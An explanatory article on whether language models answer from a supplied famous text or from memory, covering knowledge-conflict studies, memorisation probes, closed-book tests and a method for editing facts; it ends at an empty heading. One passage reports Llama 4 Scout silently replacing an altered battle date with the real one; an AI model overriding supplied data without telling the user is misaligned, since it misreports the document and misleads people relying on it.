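# Do language models read a famous text they are given, or recite what they know about it?

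## What it means for a model to read a text or to recite

A language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text and then writes replies to whatever a user types. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and each round adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. What the model retains of the training text is in its weights rather than in a stored copy, and researchers call it parametric knowledge, or simply memory. A user can also give the model a question together with a document, such as a contract, novel or statute. This document, the supplied text, is input to the model and does not change its weights.

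A model can answer a question about a well-known work from the text in its input or from its weights. If a user pastes the whole of *The Great Gatsby* into the input and asks who narrates it, the reply "Nick Carraway" may come from either source, since the model would probably have given the same name without the novel. The source matters little for a trivia question but a good deal for a grounded task, whose output should rest on the supplied document alone, such as summarising a particular draft of a bill when newspapers have covered a different version.

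### Two informal tests

In May 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raised the amount of text Claude could take in at once from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 100,000 tokens are about 75,000 words. To demonstrate the change, staff rewrote one line of *The Great Gatsby* (72,000 tokens) so that Mr. Carraway was "a software engineer that works on machine learning tooling at Anthropic." They then gave the whole novel to a model called Claude-Instant and asked it to spot what was different. It answered correctly in 22 seconds.

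No edition of the novel has a software engineer in it, so the detail in the reply must have come from the supplied text. The model may have found the line by comparing the copy with a remembered *Gatsby*. But it could also have found it without knowing the book, because machine learning is out of place in a novel from 1925. *TimeStampEval* (2025), in a short history of these "needle-in-a-haystack" searches, notes that the later Claude 3 Opus could flag sentences that seemed out of place. The staff had also told the model that there was something to find. A harder test would be to change Carraway's job from selling bonds to selling insurance and then ask what he does for a living, without warning the model about the change.

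The second test is messier and more instructive. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its first Opus model with a context window of a million tokens. The same day, a user called ck_one posted a result in the Hacker News thread *Claude Opus 4.6* (HellsMaddy, 2026). ck_one had given the model the first four Harry Potter books, about 733,000 tokens, and asked for every spell in them. The model found 49 of the 50 "officially documented" spells, missing only Slugulus Eructo, a vomiting spell.

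Other users quickly objected that the model could have learned a list of these spells from the web and produced it without using the books. Such lists are common online; the fan-made Harry Potter Wiki has an alphabetical one. ck_one tried the question again with no books and no web search, and about 13 to 15 spells were missing. Another user got 42 that way. A third told the model that there were 50 and got 50 entries, with a warning that a few might have come from the films.

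The model may have recalled the dozen or so extra spells from memory rather than read them in the text. One commenter, Grimblewald, pointed out that several hundred thousand tokens of Harry Potter may also act as a cue, bringing out a memorised list that a bare question does not.

Then there is the spell that the model missed. A user called zamadatix searched all seven books for "slugulus" and "eructo" and found neither. In the scene in question Ron's wand misfires and he belches up slugs, but nobody speaks an incantation, and the wiki's source for the name is a Lego video game. So the answer key was wrong, and the one error was no error. If anything it is the best sign in the whole thread that the model was using the books, since a recited fan list might well have included the name. (It is one item, though, and a recited list can lose an item for no particular reason.)

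Several commenters suggested fixing the test by adding a fifty-first spell to the books, or by replacing every spell's name with an invented one, and checking what the model returns.

### When text and memory disagree

Those repairs create what researchers call a context-memory conflict, in which text in the model's input (its "context") contradicts the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) distinguishes this from the related problems of contradictions between documents in the same input and a memory that yields different answers when the question is reworded.

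*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes an early case that also involved Harry Potter. Researchers at OpenAI gave a summarising model a version of the story in which many characters had new names. The model turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort, although the character had a different name in that version. A commenter in the thread that HellsMaddy opened described a similar case with the complaint to Ea-nasir, a Babylonian clay tablet that is famous online. The commenter encoded a translation of it in base64, a mechanical way of writing data as letters and digits, and asked a model to decode it. The model recognised the text and returned the most popular translation instead of the one in the input. This is only an anecdote, but decoding requires no knowledge of the tablet, so it is hard to see where the other translation came from if not from memory.

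For a famous work, "memory" covers at least three things. One is the wording of the work itself, which can be stored in the weights almost whole. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby*. Another is what other people have written about the work, such as plot summaries, criticism, a program's documentation, or answers on a forum. *Speak, Memory* (2023), a study of which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 know, links that knowledge to how often a book appears on the web, and attributes both to the book's popularity. It found text from books still in copyright in places such as Goodreads and Amazon reviews and study aids on Quizlet and LitCharts. A model may therefore have been trained on a novel's best-known passages many times through other people's writing about it.

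Secondhand knowledge is hard to recognise from its wording. *Attention Flows* (2026) had nine models summarise 150 novels, sometimes from the text and sometimes from only the title and author. The summaries shared very little phrasing with Wikipedia's. This does not rule out Wikipedia as a source, because a model can repeat an account of a plot without copying any of its sentences.

The last ingredient is general expectation about what usually happens in works of this kind or what this sort of character tends to do. The OpenAI researchers saw this in 2021 when their model summarised a prequel to the Hunger Games trilogy and included characters from the trilogy who are not in the prequel.

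Expectation and retelling can also reinforce each other. *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a July 2026 post by the blogger shubhamg, gives an example from the sitcom *Seinfeld*. In one episode's script, Jerry takes a lie-detector test, and his friend George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him a line of advice. When the blogger typed a sloppy question that correctly had Jerry as the one with something to hide, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected Jerry to George in 19 of 30 runs. A tidy question about who took the test got a wrong answer in only 1 of 180 runs. The newer Opus 5 wrongly corrected the sloppy question in 2 of 30 runs. The blogger suggests that the George version either circulates more widely in retellings or fits the character better, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

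Those runs did not include the script, so they tested only memory. They are still relevant to reading because they show that a model's memory of a famous work may include something the work does not contain. A user who pasted in the unaltered script could therefore create a context-memory conflict without knowing it.

### Why fame makes the question hard

A correct answer about the details of an obscure document is decent evidence that the model read it, because the model has no memorized information about it to recite. This is why some Hacker News commenters wanted to run the spell test on an unpublished manuscript or little-known fan fiction.

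A model's memory of a famous document matches the text nearly everywhere, so a correct answer usually doesn't show whether the model read the text or recited it. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because a model could correctly answer a hundred questions about an ordinary copy of *Gatsby* either way. A page citation doesn't settle the matter either, since the model can find a passage that fits an answer it already had. Reading and reciting give different answers only where the copy differs from the known version, as with an amended statute, an early draft, a less popular translation, or a program that someone has modified.

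The user most needs the model to read where the given text differs from the famous version. If the model recites there instead, its wrong answer will be true of the famous version, so a human checker who also knows that version will probably accept it.

### Swapping names in passages

Systematic research on this goes back to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues at Apple and the University of California, Irvine. They studied systems that answer a question with the help of a retrieved passage. They took questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced that answer everywhere in the passage with another. In their example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the original passage, the country declared war on Germany in 1917; in the altered one, Germany is replaced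 with Taiwan. The model answered "Germany" with both passages.

Most of the experiments used T5, a model from Google that the team had trained further on question-answering data. They counted only questions that the model got right with the original passage, and sorted its answers to the altered passage into original, substitute and other. From the first two they computed a memorization ratio:

original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

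A model that always followed the passage would score zero. The model trained on Natural Questions, a standard set of general-knowledge questions, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer in as many as 20% of cases. A model trained on questions about news articles gave the original answer in as many as 75%. On familiar questions, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5, with 60 million weights, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion.

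The ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in the training data, and 1.5% on the rest. Mixing altered passages into the training data reduced the 27.1% to 1.9%, and accuracy on unaltered questions whose answers had not appeared there rose by about seven points.

It is less clear how far this carries over to a chatbot and a novel. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) concluded that most of the memory in such systems came from the extra training on question-answering data rather than the general training before it. Memory of that kind is narrower than a chatbot's familiarity with *Gatsby*. The same study gave its models many passages at once and, as *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) recounts, found that with good retrieval they relied almost entirely on the passages. *Tug-of-War* also cites an argument by Xie and colleagues (2023)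 that models may discount a swapped passage because it is no longer coherent. A passage about a 1917 declaration of war on Taiwan is a fair example. Human graders had judged 84% of the ordinary swaps fluent, against 98% of the original passages.

The method became widely used anyway, and *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) calls it the most popular way to test conflicting knowledge. In 2026 Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with a simplified version, in which an input might state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask what the capital is. Larger models still tended to rely more on memory, but changing only the wording of the question could shift the result by tens of percentage points. Every model was more likely to follow the text when a longer, coherent passage supported the false statement.

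They also asked for the same facts without the false statement, a check that the 2021 study lacked. Some small models could not name a book's author even then. These models had almost never given the real author when the input named a different one, which looks like faithful reading but happened because they had no remembered author to recite.

### Four outcomes on an altered text

T5 replied with a short phrase, and the scoring compared that phrase with the expected answer word for word, so three categories were enough. Current chat models write whole sentences and can mention both versions, so scoring them requires a fourth category.

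| Outcome | Example, where the passage has Taiwan in place of Germany |
|---|---|
| Text answer | "Taiwan" |
| Memory answer | "Germany" |
| Flagged conflict | "The passage says Taiwan, but the United States fought Germany" |
| Other | "France", or no answer at all |

Whether a model should resist a false passage depends on the task. Someone who asks about the war wants the correct answer, Germany, while someone who asks what this document says needs to hear about Taiwan. In a grounded task, then, the memory answer is a failure even though it is true. Longpre and colleagues do grant that a model may have good reason to doubt an absurd substitution. A plain text answer is faithful but doesn't show that the copy is odd, whereas an answer that flags the conflict serves both people.

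The other answers need to be read by hand. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of them from ordinary swaps and found that nearly half were made up and appeared nowhere in the passage. After one swap, for instance, the passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" (it really means "the crazy chicken"), and the model answered "the oiled bird". But one in five was a text answer or a memory answer in slightly different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", which the word-for-word comparison had missed.

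## Testing what the model knows without the document

An altered passage can show that a model is reciting only if the model has memorized the original fact. For the capital of Poland, researchers can check this by asking one question without the passage. A novel is harder to check because a model may have memorized the plot but not the wording, or one chapter almost word for word and little else. Researchers therefore use several memory probes. In each, they give the model a small piece of the work, or only its title, and check what the model can add from its weights.

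### Filling in a masked name

The masked-name test, or name cloze, comes from *Speak, Memory*. The team took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, blanked out the name and asked the model to fill it in. In one passage, somebody "dressed and hatted" comes through a door with a cup of tea. The right answer is Gerty, but nothing in the passage indicates that. One of the researchers scored 0% without looking anything up, and always answering "Mary" would have scored 0.6%.

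The team tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 100 such passages from each of 571 works of fiction. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter book and 49% on *Jane Eyre*. It averaged about 24% on novels from before 1923, and about the same on science fiction and fantasy, but only 2.6% on Pulitzer Prize nominees and 1.7% on novels by Black authors. The low score on Pulitzer nominees shows that a book's standing with critics is a poor guide to how well a model knows it.

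A high score doesn't show whether the model remembers the wording or only recognises the book and knows its cast. Alice appears throughout her book, so a model that recognises Wonderland can answer "Alice" without remembering the sentence. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) pointed out this weakness in *OWL* and balanced the names in their own version of the test.

BERT, an older model from Google, scored close to zero on almost every book in the test but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. One of BERT's training collections supposedly held free books by unpublished authors, but the team found the novel there, along with other commercially published books.

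When ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered with a wrong name, it was more likely to come from a book they had memorised than from one they had not. So names from famous novels can appear in a model's answers about obscure ones.

The team then gave GPT-4 random 250-word passages and asked when each book first came out. Its guesses were off by an average of 0.6 years for the 10% of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the 10% it knew least. The text itself can help to date a passage (a mention of an aeroplane rules out 1750), but the team suspected that the model was recognising books such as *Pride and Prejudice* and recalling their publication dates.

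The team also asked how much time passes within the passage, which is harder to answer by looking up a fact. GPT-4 did somewhat better on the best-known tenth of books, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the team compared the top and bottom fifths. Memory seems to help more with facts about a book than with working out what happens on a page, though the timing estimates were too rough to settle this.

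### Continuing a passage

The most direct way to test whether a model has memorized a work's wording is to give it the start of a passage and see whether it writes the rest. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to 200 books and 14 models. The models' weights are public, so the researchers could calculate how likely a model was to produce a given continuation without having to generate it.

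They took 100 tokens of a book, used the first 50 as the prompt, and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the text before it. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, the product p would be only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book, which for *The Great Gatsby* meant roughly 27,000 passages. For one quotation from the novel, a model in Meta's first Llama series had a p of 35%, so it would produce the quotation exactly about once in every three attempts.

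Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. The larger Llama models were the notable exception, but even their averages hid large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of its training data. But it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. For Harry Potter, 43% of the text lay in continuations that the model would get exactly right at least half the time. Given only the book's first few words, it could produce a nearly perfect copy of the entire book. It had memorised under 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Finding out whether a model has memorised a particular document therefore requires testing that document.

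Cooper and colleagues also checked the method for false positives. They ran it on novels published in 2025, after the Llama models' training had ended, and found only copyright notices and popular quotations. They then ran it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* with Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 could continue four short passages, all famous quotations that it had probably learned elsewhere. One came from the King James Bible and another from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention.

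When the researchers lengthened the opening from 25 tokens to as many as 800, Llama could continue more of each book in its training data, though the gains levelled off and some passages never appeared. So a longer text from the user can bring out memory that a shorter one does not, as the Hacker News commenter Grimblewald had suggested about the Harry Potter books. But 800 tokens is far less text than four novels, and the experiment measured exact continuation rather than answers to questions.

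Outsiders cannot make this calculation for most commercial models, because they can't see the probabilities. For *Extracting books from production language models*, researchers gave four such models the first line or so of a book and then asked them, over and over, to continue. They tried 13 books in August and September 2025, and counted only near-exact runs of at least 100 words, in the right order. For the first Harry Potter book, the best runs gave these results:

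| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest near-exact run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

These figures can't be used to rank the models' memories, because the researchers used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% partly reflects that refusal. When the researchers started it from later chapters, it produced text missing from the first attempt. Harry Potter was also unusual, since most combinations of model and book yielded 10% or less. All four models failed at the first step with a novel published at the end of July 2025, which they could hardly have seen.

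GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0% on a continuation test of *A Game of Thrones*, but the text it wrote used George R. R. Martin's characters and events in new sentences. Ser Waymar raises his sword against the pale creatures called the Others while Will watches helplessly, much as happens in the book's opening. The researchers saw the same pattern with every model and book, although they only looked at samples and did not measure it. A model that fails to continue a novel may still be able to answer most questions about its plot.

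### Recognising a work

A user can also show the model a passage and ask for the title and author. Srivastava and colleagues compared this with the masked-name test, using translations to separate knowledge of a work from memory of its words. They took passages from 20 English novels, matched them with published translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, and made machine translations into six more languages, including Yoruba, Tahitian and Sesotho. They searched for existing translations into those six languages and found none, so the models could not have memorised the wording of the machine translations.

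GPT-4o named the book and its author for 69.4% of the new translations but filled in only 6.3% of the masked names. On average, the models recognised the book 63.8% of the time in English and 47.2% of the time in the published translations. Shuffling the words in the published translations lowered this rate by only about 7%, so recognition depended little on word order. A version of GPT-4o that takes audio recognised books read aloud up to 75.5% of the time.

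Recognising a book is weak evidence that a model remembers any sentence of it. Recognition still matters when the model is supposed to answer from the text it is given, because it can instead draw on everything it has learned about the work, including other people's summaries. Some researchers therefore replace all the names in a screenplay before they test whether a model can read it.

The probes work best together. For *ANIMASK*, a study of how models play fictional characters, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed stories that no model remembered. They chose 20 English short stories published in magazines in 2026 and 20 unpublished scripts for short Chinese dramas. Then they ran five probes on six recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

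| Probe | What the model gets | What it has to supply | What success mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The first 300 words | Which work it is | Knowledge about the work |
| Masked name | About 50 words with one name blanked out | The name | Wording, or recognition plus the cast |
| Continuation | 60 words | The exact words that follow | Wording |
| Ending | The title and a synopsis of the set-up | The ending | Knowledge about the work, or a good guess |
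| Title | Title, author and magazine | Whether it knows the story | Knowledge about the work |

Several probes suggested that a model had memorized a text, but Zhang and colleagues checked each one by hand and found that none of the results came from memory. Some of the names were easy to guess, and every scene in the scripts began with the same kind of heading, which made the next words predictable. The team replaced one story because any model could guess its masked names. When a model predicted an ending correctly, they kept the story if the ending just followed the conventions of its genre.

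The scores on these probes therefore need a baseline, because a model can predict how a romance ends without having read about that romance. The clean result also covers only new and unpublished work, so it does not show how much of *Jane Eyre* the same six models could recite.

### Recounting a work from its title

The last probe supplies no text from the work. In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) gave six models, most of them small, the title and author of each of several well-known books and asked for very detailed plot summaries. The models wrote five summaries of each book. The same six models then scored the summaries from 1 to 10 against human-written ones from SparkNotes, a study-guide site.

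Summaries of most books averaged between 6 and 7, and those of *Pride and Prejudice* did best, at 7.46. On the scale Coronado-Blázquez used, a 6 meant a summary had most of the major plot points but missed key details or characters, and a 7 meant it had all the major events and characters but simplified the subplots. Marks varied considerably between judges and between attempts. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, was near 0.9 for every model and helped little, because summaries with almost the same score could get very different marks from the judges.

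A model could also match SparkNotes by remembering SparkNotes or a similar guide. So the test shows that a model can summarize a famous plot fairly well without being given the book, but not that it remembers the book itself.

When a work is too obscure to have study guides, a model may draw on other sources. Jordan Sand tested this in 2026 by asking a model about an obscure diary without supplying the text, and the model answered with material from popular sources. This was not a failure of reading, since the model had no text to read, but a user who had not seen the diary could not easily have told that the answer came from somewhere else.

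### The closed-book test

Memory probes measure what a model knows about a work in general, while a closed-book test shows whether it can already answer the particular questions a researcher wants to use. The researcher asks the model the same questions with and without the document and compares the scores. The method works for code repositories and research papers as well as novels.

NovelQA, a benchmark from 2024 with questions about long novels, shows why this is worth doing. GPT-4 answered 60.94% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the novels. Some of that was luck, since each question had four options. If GPT-4 knew a share k of the answers and picked blindly on the rest, then

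k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 = 0.6094

which makes k about 48%. Even this may be too high, because a model can often rule out an implausible option without knowing the book. Still, a model that read nothing could have looked like a fairly competent reader on this test.

It is tempting to subtract the closed-book score from the score with the text and call the difference the share of answers that the model read. This is wrong. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right with a novel and 60 right without it. The answers might break down like this:

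| | Right without the novel | Wrong without the novel |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the novel** | 55 | 35 |
| **Wrong with the novel** | 5 | 5 |

The difference of 30 is the 35 questions on which the novel helped minus the 5 on which it hurt. It doesn't show how the model answered the 55 questions it got right both with and without the novel. The model may have recited all 55 answers, or looked them all up in the novel even though it already knew them. So if reading explains the 35 new correct answers, the model got between 35 and 90 of its correct answers by reading, and the difference of 30 is too low.

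A question-by-question table is therefore more useful than two totals, and it takes no extra runs. DetectiveQA, a benchmark built on detective novels, also compares the answers models give when they have the novel with the answers they give from the question alone. This check is especially important for detective stories, because anyone who discusses the full plot of a famous mystery will name the murderer.

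However, the table does not rule out that memory contributed to the 35. The paper introducing NoCha, a 2024 benchmark of true and false claims about recent novels, argues that a model can fail a question closed-book and still get help from memory once it has the text, because the names, the setting and whole pages of the original wording serve as cues.

The memory probes support this objection because they show that supplying text can change what a model can recall. Llama continued more passages correctly when Cooper and colleagues gave it a longer opening, and GPT-4o recognised most of the passages that Srivastava and colleagues showed it, even in languages where it could not have seen them. Neither experiment tested answers to questions about a whole novel, so they don't show how often this happens with such questions.

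A closed-book score can also be too low for a duller reason. A chat model may decline to answer because it has no document in front of it, although it would have given the right answer if pressed. (The masked-name prompt in *Speak, Memory* dealt with this by ordering the model to guess even when it was uncertain.)

If a model can answer most of the questions without the document, they are bad questions for testing whether it reads, but even if it can't, memory may still have helped it answer with the document. Using new books, as NoCha did, is a stronger precaution, but it becomes less effective over time. A novel that was new in 2024 may be in the training data of a model released in 2026, along with two years of reviews.

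### Summaries with the book and without it

Summaries are harder to compare than answers to questions, because questions have right answers, while two good summaries of *Ulysses* might have little in common. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) compared summaries that models wrote from memory with summaries they wrote from the full text, for 25 classics from the *Iliad* to *Mrs. Dalloway*. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can both take in about a million tokens, enough for the longest book, *The Count of Monte Cristo*, at close to 600,000 tokens.

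For the memory condition, the researchers gave each model the title and author and reused Coronado-Blázquez's instructions. The model had to recount the plot in detail and summarise the original book rather than a film or television version. For the full-text condition, they pasted in the book, left the title and author out of the instructions, and told the model not to use anything it already knew. Each model wrote five summaries per book in each condition.

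The researchers then paired every memory summary with every full-text summary, which made 25 pairs per book. A judge, either GPT-4.1 or Gemini, decided which of the two was more complete. A win for memory counted as 1, a tie as 0 and a win for the full text as −1, so that

book score = wins for memory − wins for the full text

and ran from −25 to 25. A score of −15, for instance, could mean that the full text won 20 comparisons and lost 5. The whole experiment ran twice, at a lower and a higher temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.

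Summaries written with the full text beat those written from memory on average, for both models, with both judges and at both temperatures. Many books scored below −20. As a judge, GPT-4.1 rated the memory summaries more favorably than Gemini did, but the two largely agreed about which summaries were better. This is decent evidence that the models got something from the books that they could not produce from memory, even for novels this famous.

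There were some striking exceptions:

- *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, so memory won nearly every time. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the scores were between −3 and −25.
- *Ulysses* favoured memory in most combinations of writer and judge, but its scores moved a lot with the temperature.
- *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 in some combinations.

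Fu and colleagues read samples of the summaries for these four works and mostly agreed with the judges. They also found that some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, although the model had room to write more. Gemini tended to summarize books chapter by chapter, and Dante's poem has many chapters, so it may have stopped early. In that case, the summary from memory was judged better because the full-text summary was unfinished. GPT-4.1 did better with the text, given the same poem and instructions, so the problem was at least partly with Gemini.

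The researchers suggest that the result for *The Count of Monte Cristo* may reflect a known weakness, that models overlook material in the middle of long inputs. This is plausible for a book of half a million words, but much less plausible for *Hamlet*, which is a small fraction of that length. They also suggest that verse, drama and complicated structure make a text hard to summarise, but four works out of 25 are too few to test this.

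A bigger limitation of the scoring is that the judge saw only the two summaries, never the book. It was asked which summary was more complete and had events or characters that the other lacked, but not whether any of it was true. A scene that a model remembered from a film, or made up, could therefore count in a summary's favour. The judge also always saw the memory summary first, so any preference for the first or second position would have helped the same side in every comparison. Each summary took part in five comparisons, so one unfinished summary could lose its side five points.

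The experiment also cannot show whether the full-text summaries came from the text or from memory, because telling a model not to use its previous knowledge does not remove that knowledge. A summary written with *Jane Eyre* in the input may be more complete because the model read the novel, or because the novel helped it remember, a possibility the NoCha team raised, and the scores would look the same in either case.

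An earlier comparison had the opposite result. In *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching*, Saxena, Tang and Keller (2025) asked GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B to summarise books and film scripts, either from the whole document or from the title and year alone. They scored these against human-written summaries using ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. A perfect match scores 100.

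| Model and material | With the full document | With only title and year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, books | 27.9 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o, film scripts | 38.9 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, books | 11.8 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, film scripts | 13.7 | 24.4 |

Both models got closer to the reference without the document. Saxena and colleagues concluded that the models probably relied on memorised content and handled long inputs badly. The trouble with long inputs explains much of the result for books. The models could take in 128,000 tokens, and the average book in the collection had about 139,000, so many did not fit. The models also often wrote incoherent or repetitive passages copied straight from the source, which would make almost any other summary look good by comparison.

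The film scripts are a fairer test, since they averaged only about 36,000 tokens and generally fitted easily in the context window. Here GPT-4o's advantage without the script shrank to three points. The reference summaries for the films came from Wikipedia, which is very likely in both models' training data. A model working from the title could score well by remembering the Wikipedia article or similar accounts, while a model working from the script had to choose what to include.

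A closer match to the reference is therefore not necessarily a closer match to the document, especially when the document is an early draft and Wikipedia describes the finished film.

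## Changing facts in a known text and scoring the answers

A closed-book test can show that a model already knows an answer, but not whether it used that knowledge once it had the document. To find out, a researcher can edit the document so that it contradicts the model's memory, then see which version the model gives. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose facts that the model demonstrably knows.
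2. Change them.
3. Carry each change through the whole document.
4. Ask the same question about the original text and the altered text.
5. Sort the answers into text answers, memory answers, flagged conflicts and others.

A mistake at any step can make reading look like reciting, or the reverse. Suppose a researcher wants to edit *The Great Gatsby* so that Nick Carraway sells insurance instead of bonds.

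### Choosing facts the model knows

The researcher first asks the model about each fact more than once without the document, because the model can guess right or go along with an answer the question suggests.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) asked each model about two rival answers to a question, in several wordings, and kept the question only if the model accepted one answer and rejected the other every time. Out of about 13,700 questions, this left 177 for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, and 7,250 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The filter is sensible, but different models face different questions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

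Researchers can also find conflicts without editing the text. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions without the source document, then kept the questions on which a model's answer contradicted it. Mixtral 8x7B's answers contradicted the document on 78% of questions about news articles but only 15% of those in TriviaQA, a trivia collection. This method is less useful for a famous novel, because the model's memory seldom contradicts it.

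The researcher must also know which edition the model remembers. According to *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026), the British *Moby-Dick* of 1851 lacks the epilogue, which changes how the story ends. A model given that edition and asked about the ending could answer from its memory of an edition with the epilogue, even though nobody had edited the text.

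### Making the change

A replacement should be of the same kind as the original and believable in its setting. Random swaps often fail this test. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, used random swaps, one of which made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of Rand Paul, the American senator. Another made a man who died in 1954 the director of *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008. A model that does not repeat such claims may be treating them as typing errors.

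Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* when they asked models to turn altered data into sentences. They changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real date. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not been born yet. Both responses draw on memory, but the model replaced the battle's date without telling the user, whereas a user could act on its objection to the album's date.

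Changing Carraway's job to selling pianos would be safer than changing it to selling insurance. Insurance is believable, but the novel already mentions it when Carraway guesses, at one of Gatsby's parties, that some young Englishmen are selling bonds, insurance or cars. A model that answers "pianos" almost certainly got the word from the edit.

The fact should also matter somewhat to the story, because changing a trivial fact may leave the rest of the story untouched, and changing a central one may turn it into nonsense. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) had a model rate, on a four-point scale, how much the later plot depended on each fact from the opening of a tale, and used only the facts in the middle two grades.

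### Carrying the change through

Carraway's job comes up in several places. He tells Tom Buchanan that he is a bond man, he keeps a dozen books on banking and investment on his shelf, and Gatsby later remarks that Carraway sells bonds. A search for "bond" finds the two conversations but not the books. It also finds a phone call near the end about stolen bonds, which concerns Gatsby's crimes and should stay as it is.

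If the researcher misses a trace of the original fact, a model that answers "bonds" may have read it in the supplied text, but the answer would still be scored as memory. A trace may also make the model more likely to answer from memory. Sun and colleagues cite a finding by Kortukov and colleagues that models were more likely to stick to their original answer if it appeared anywhere in the input, even in passing.

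*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured how much a contradiction within a text can lower accuracy in five small models with up to 3 billion weights. Each input contained an invented fact, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", among statements about the codes of other things, and the model had to supply the river's code. Accuracy was between 97% and 100% when nothing contradicted the fact. It fell to between 25% and 52% when at least one other statement gave the river a different code.

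The explanation that Liu tested involves attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the pieces of its input against each other as it writes. Each piece gets a score, and the share of attention that goes to the right statement is

share = e^s ÷ (e^s + the sum of e^t over all other pieces)

where s is the score of the right statement and t the score of each other piece. Thousands of irrelevant words with low scores barely change the share, but one rival with the same score as the right statement cuts it to a half at most. In over 126,000 trials, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the right answer's probability fell, and the length of the input explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not alter the attention directly, so the link is a correlation.

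No model could have memorised these codes, since they were made up. So if one "bonds" were left in an altered copy of *Gatsby*, even a model that had never seen the original could give answers that look like recitation.

Ahuja and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to rewrite short tales. The model negated one fact from the first act and changed whatever depended on it. If a character's nationality changed, for instance, the name might have to change too. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts to create plot holes and test whether models detected them. A test of whether models read the text or recite from memory would instead use the rewritten version throughout.

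Their experience suggests that this is hard to automate. They threw out rewrites with more than five changes, since each change was another chance for an error. Human readers then confirmed the intended contradiction in only 207 of about 300 stories. On tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words, nearly all the models they tested did little better than chance at telling whether a story contained a plot hole. Newer models may do better, but a researcher can't rely on one alone to find every leftover in a novel of 50,000 words.

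Rewriting may also make the text harder for reasons unrelated to memory. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that a regenerated passage may have different sentences, evidence in a different place, and a different chain of reasoning to the answer. It is better to change as few words as possible while keeping the text consistent, although the size of an edit can itself affect whether a model follows it.

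### Asking the question

Researchers should ask the model the same question with the original text and with the altered one. If it can't answer "What does Carraway do for a living?" from the original, its failure on the altered text isn't evidence that it is reciting.

The question must not contain the original fact. "Does Carraway enjoy selling bonds?" gives away the answer a model would recite from memory, and so does a multiple-choice list that includes "bonds". A book's unedited title can also act as a cue.

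The instruction must also make clear whether the researcher wants the document's version or the true one. Otherwise, a model given a text that says "Carraway sold pianos" could reasonably answer with the original fact, since the user may have a faulty copy. Adding "Answer only from the text below" removes the ambiguity.

### Scoring the answers

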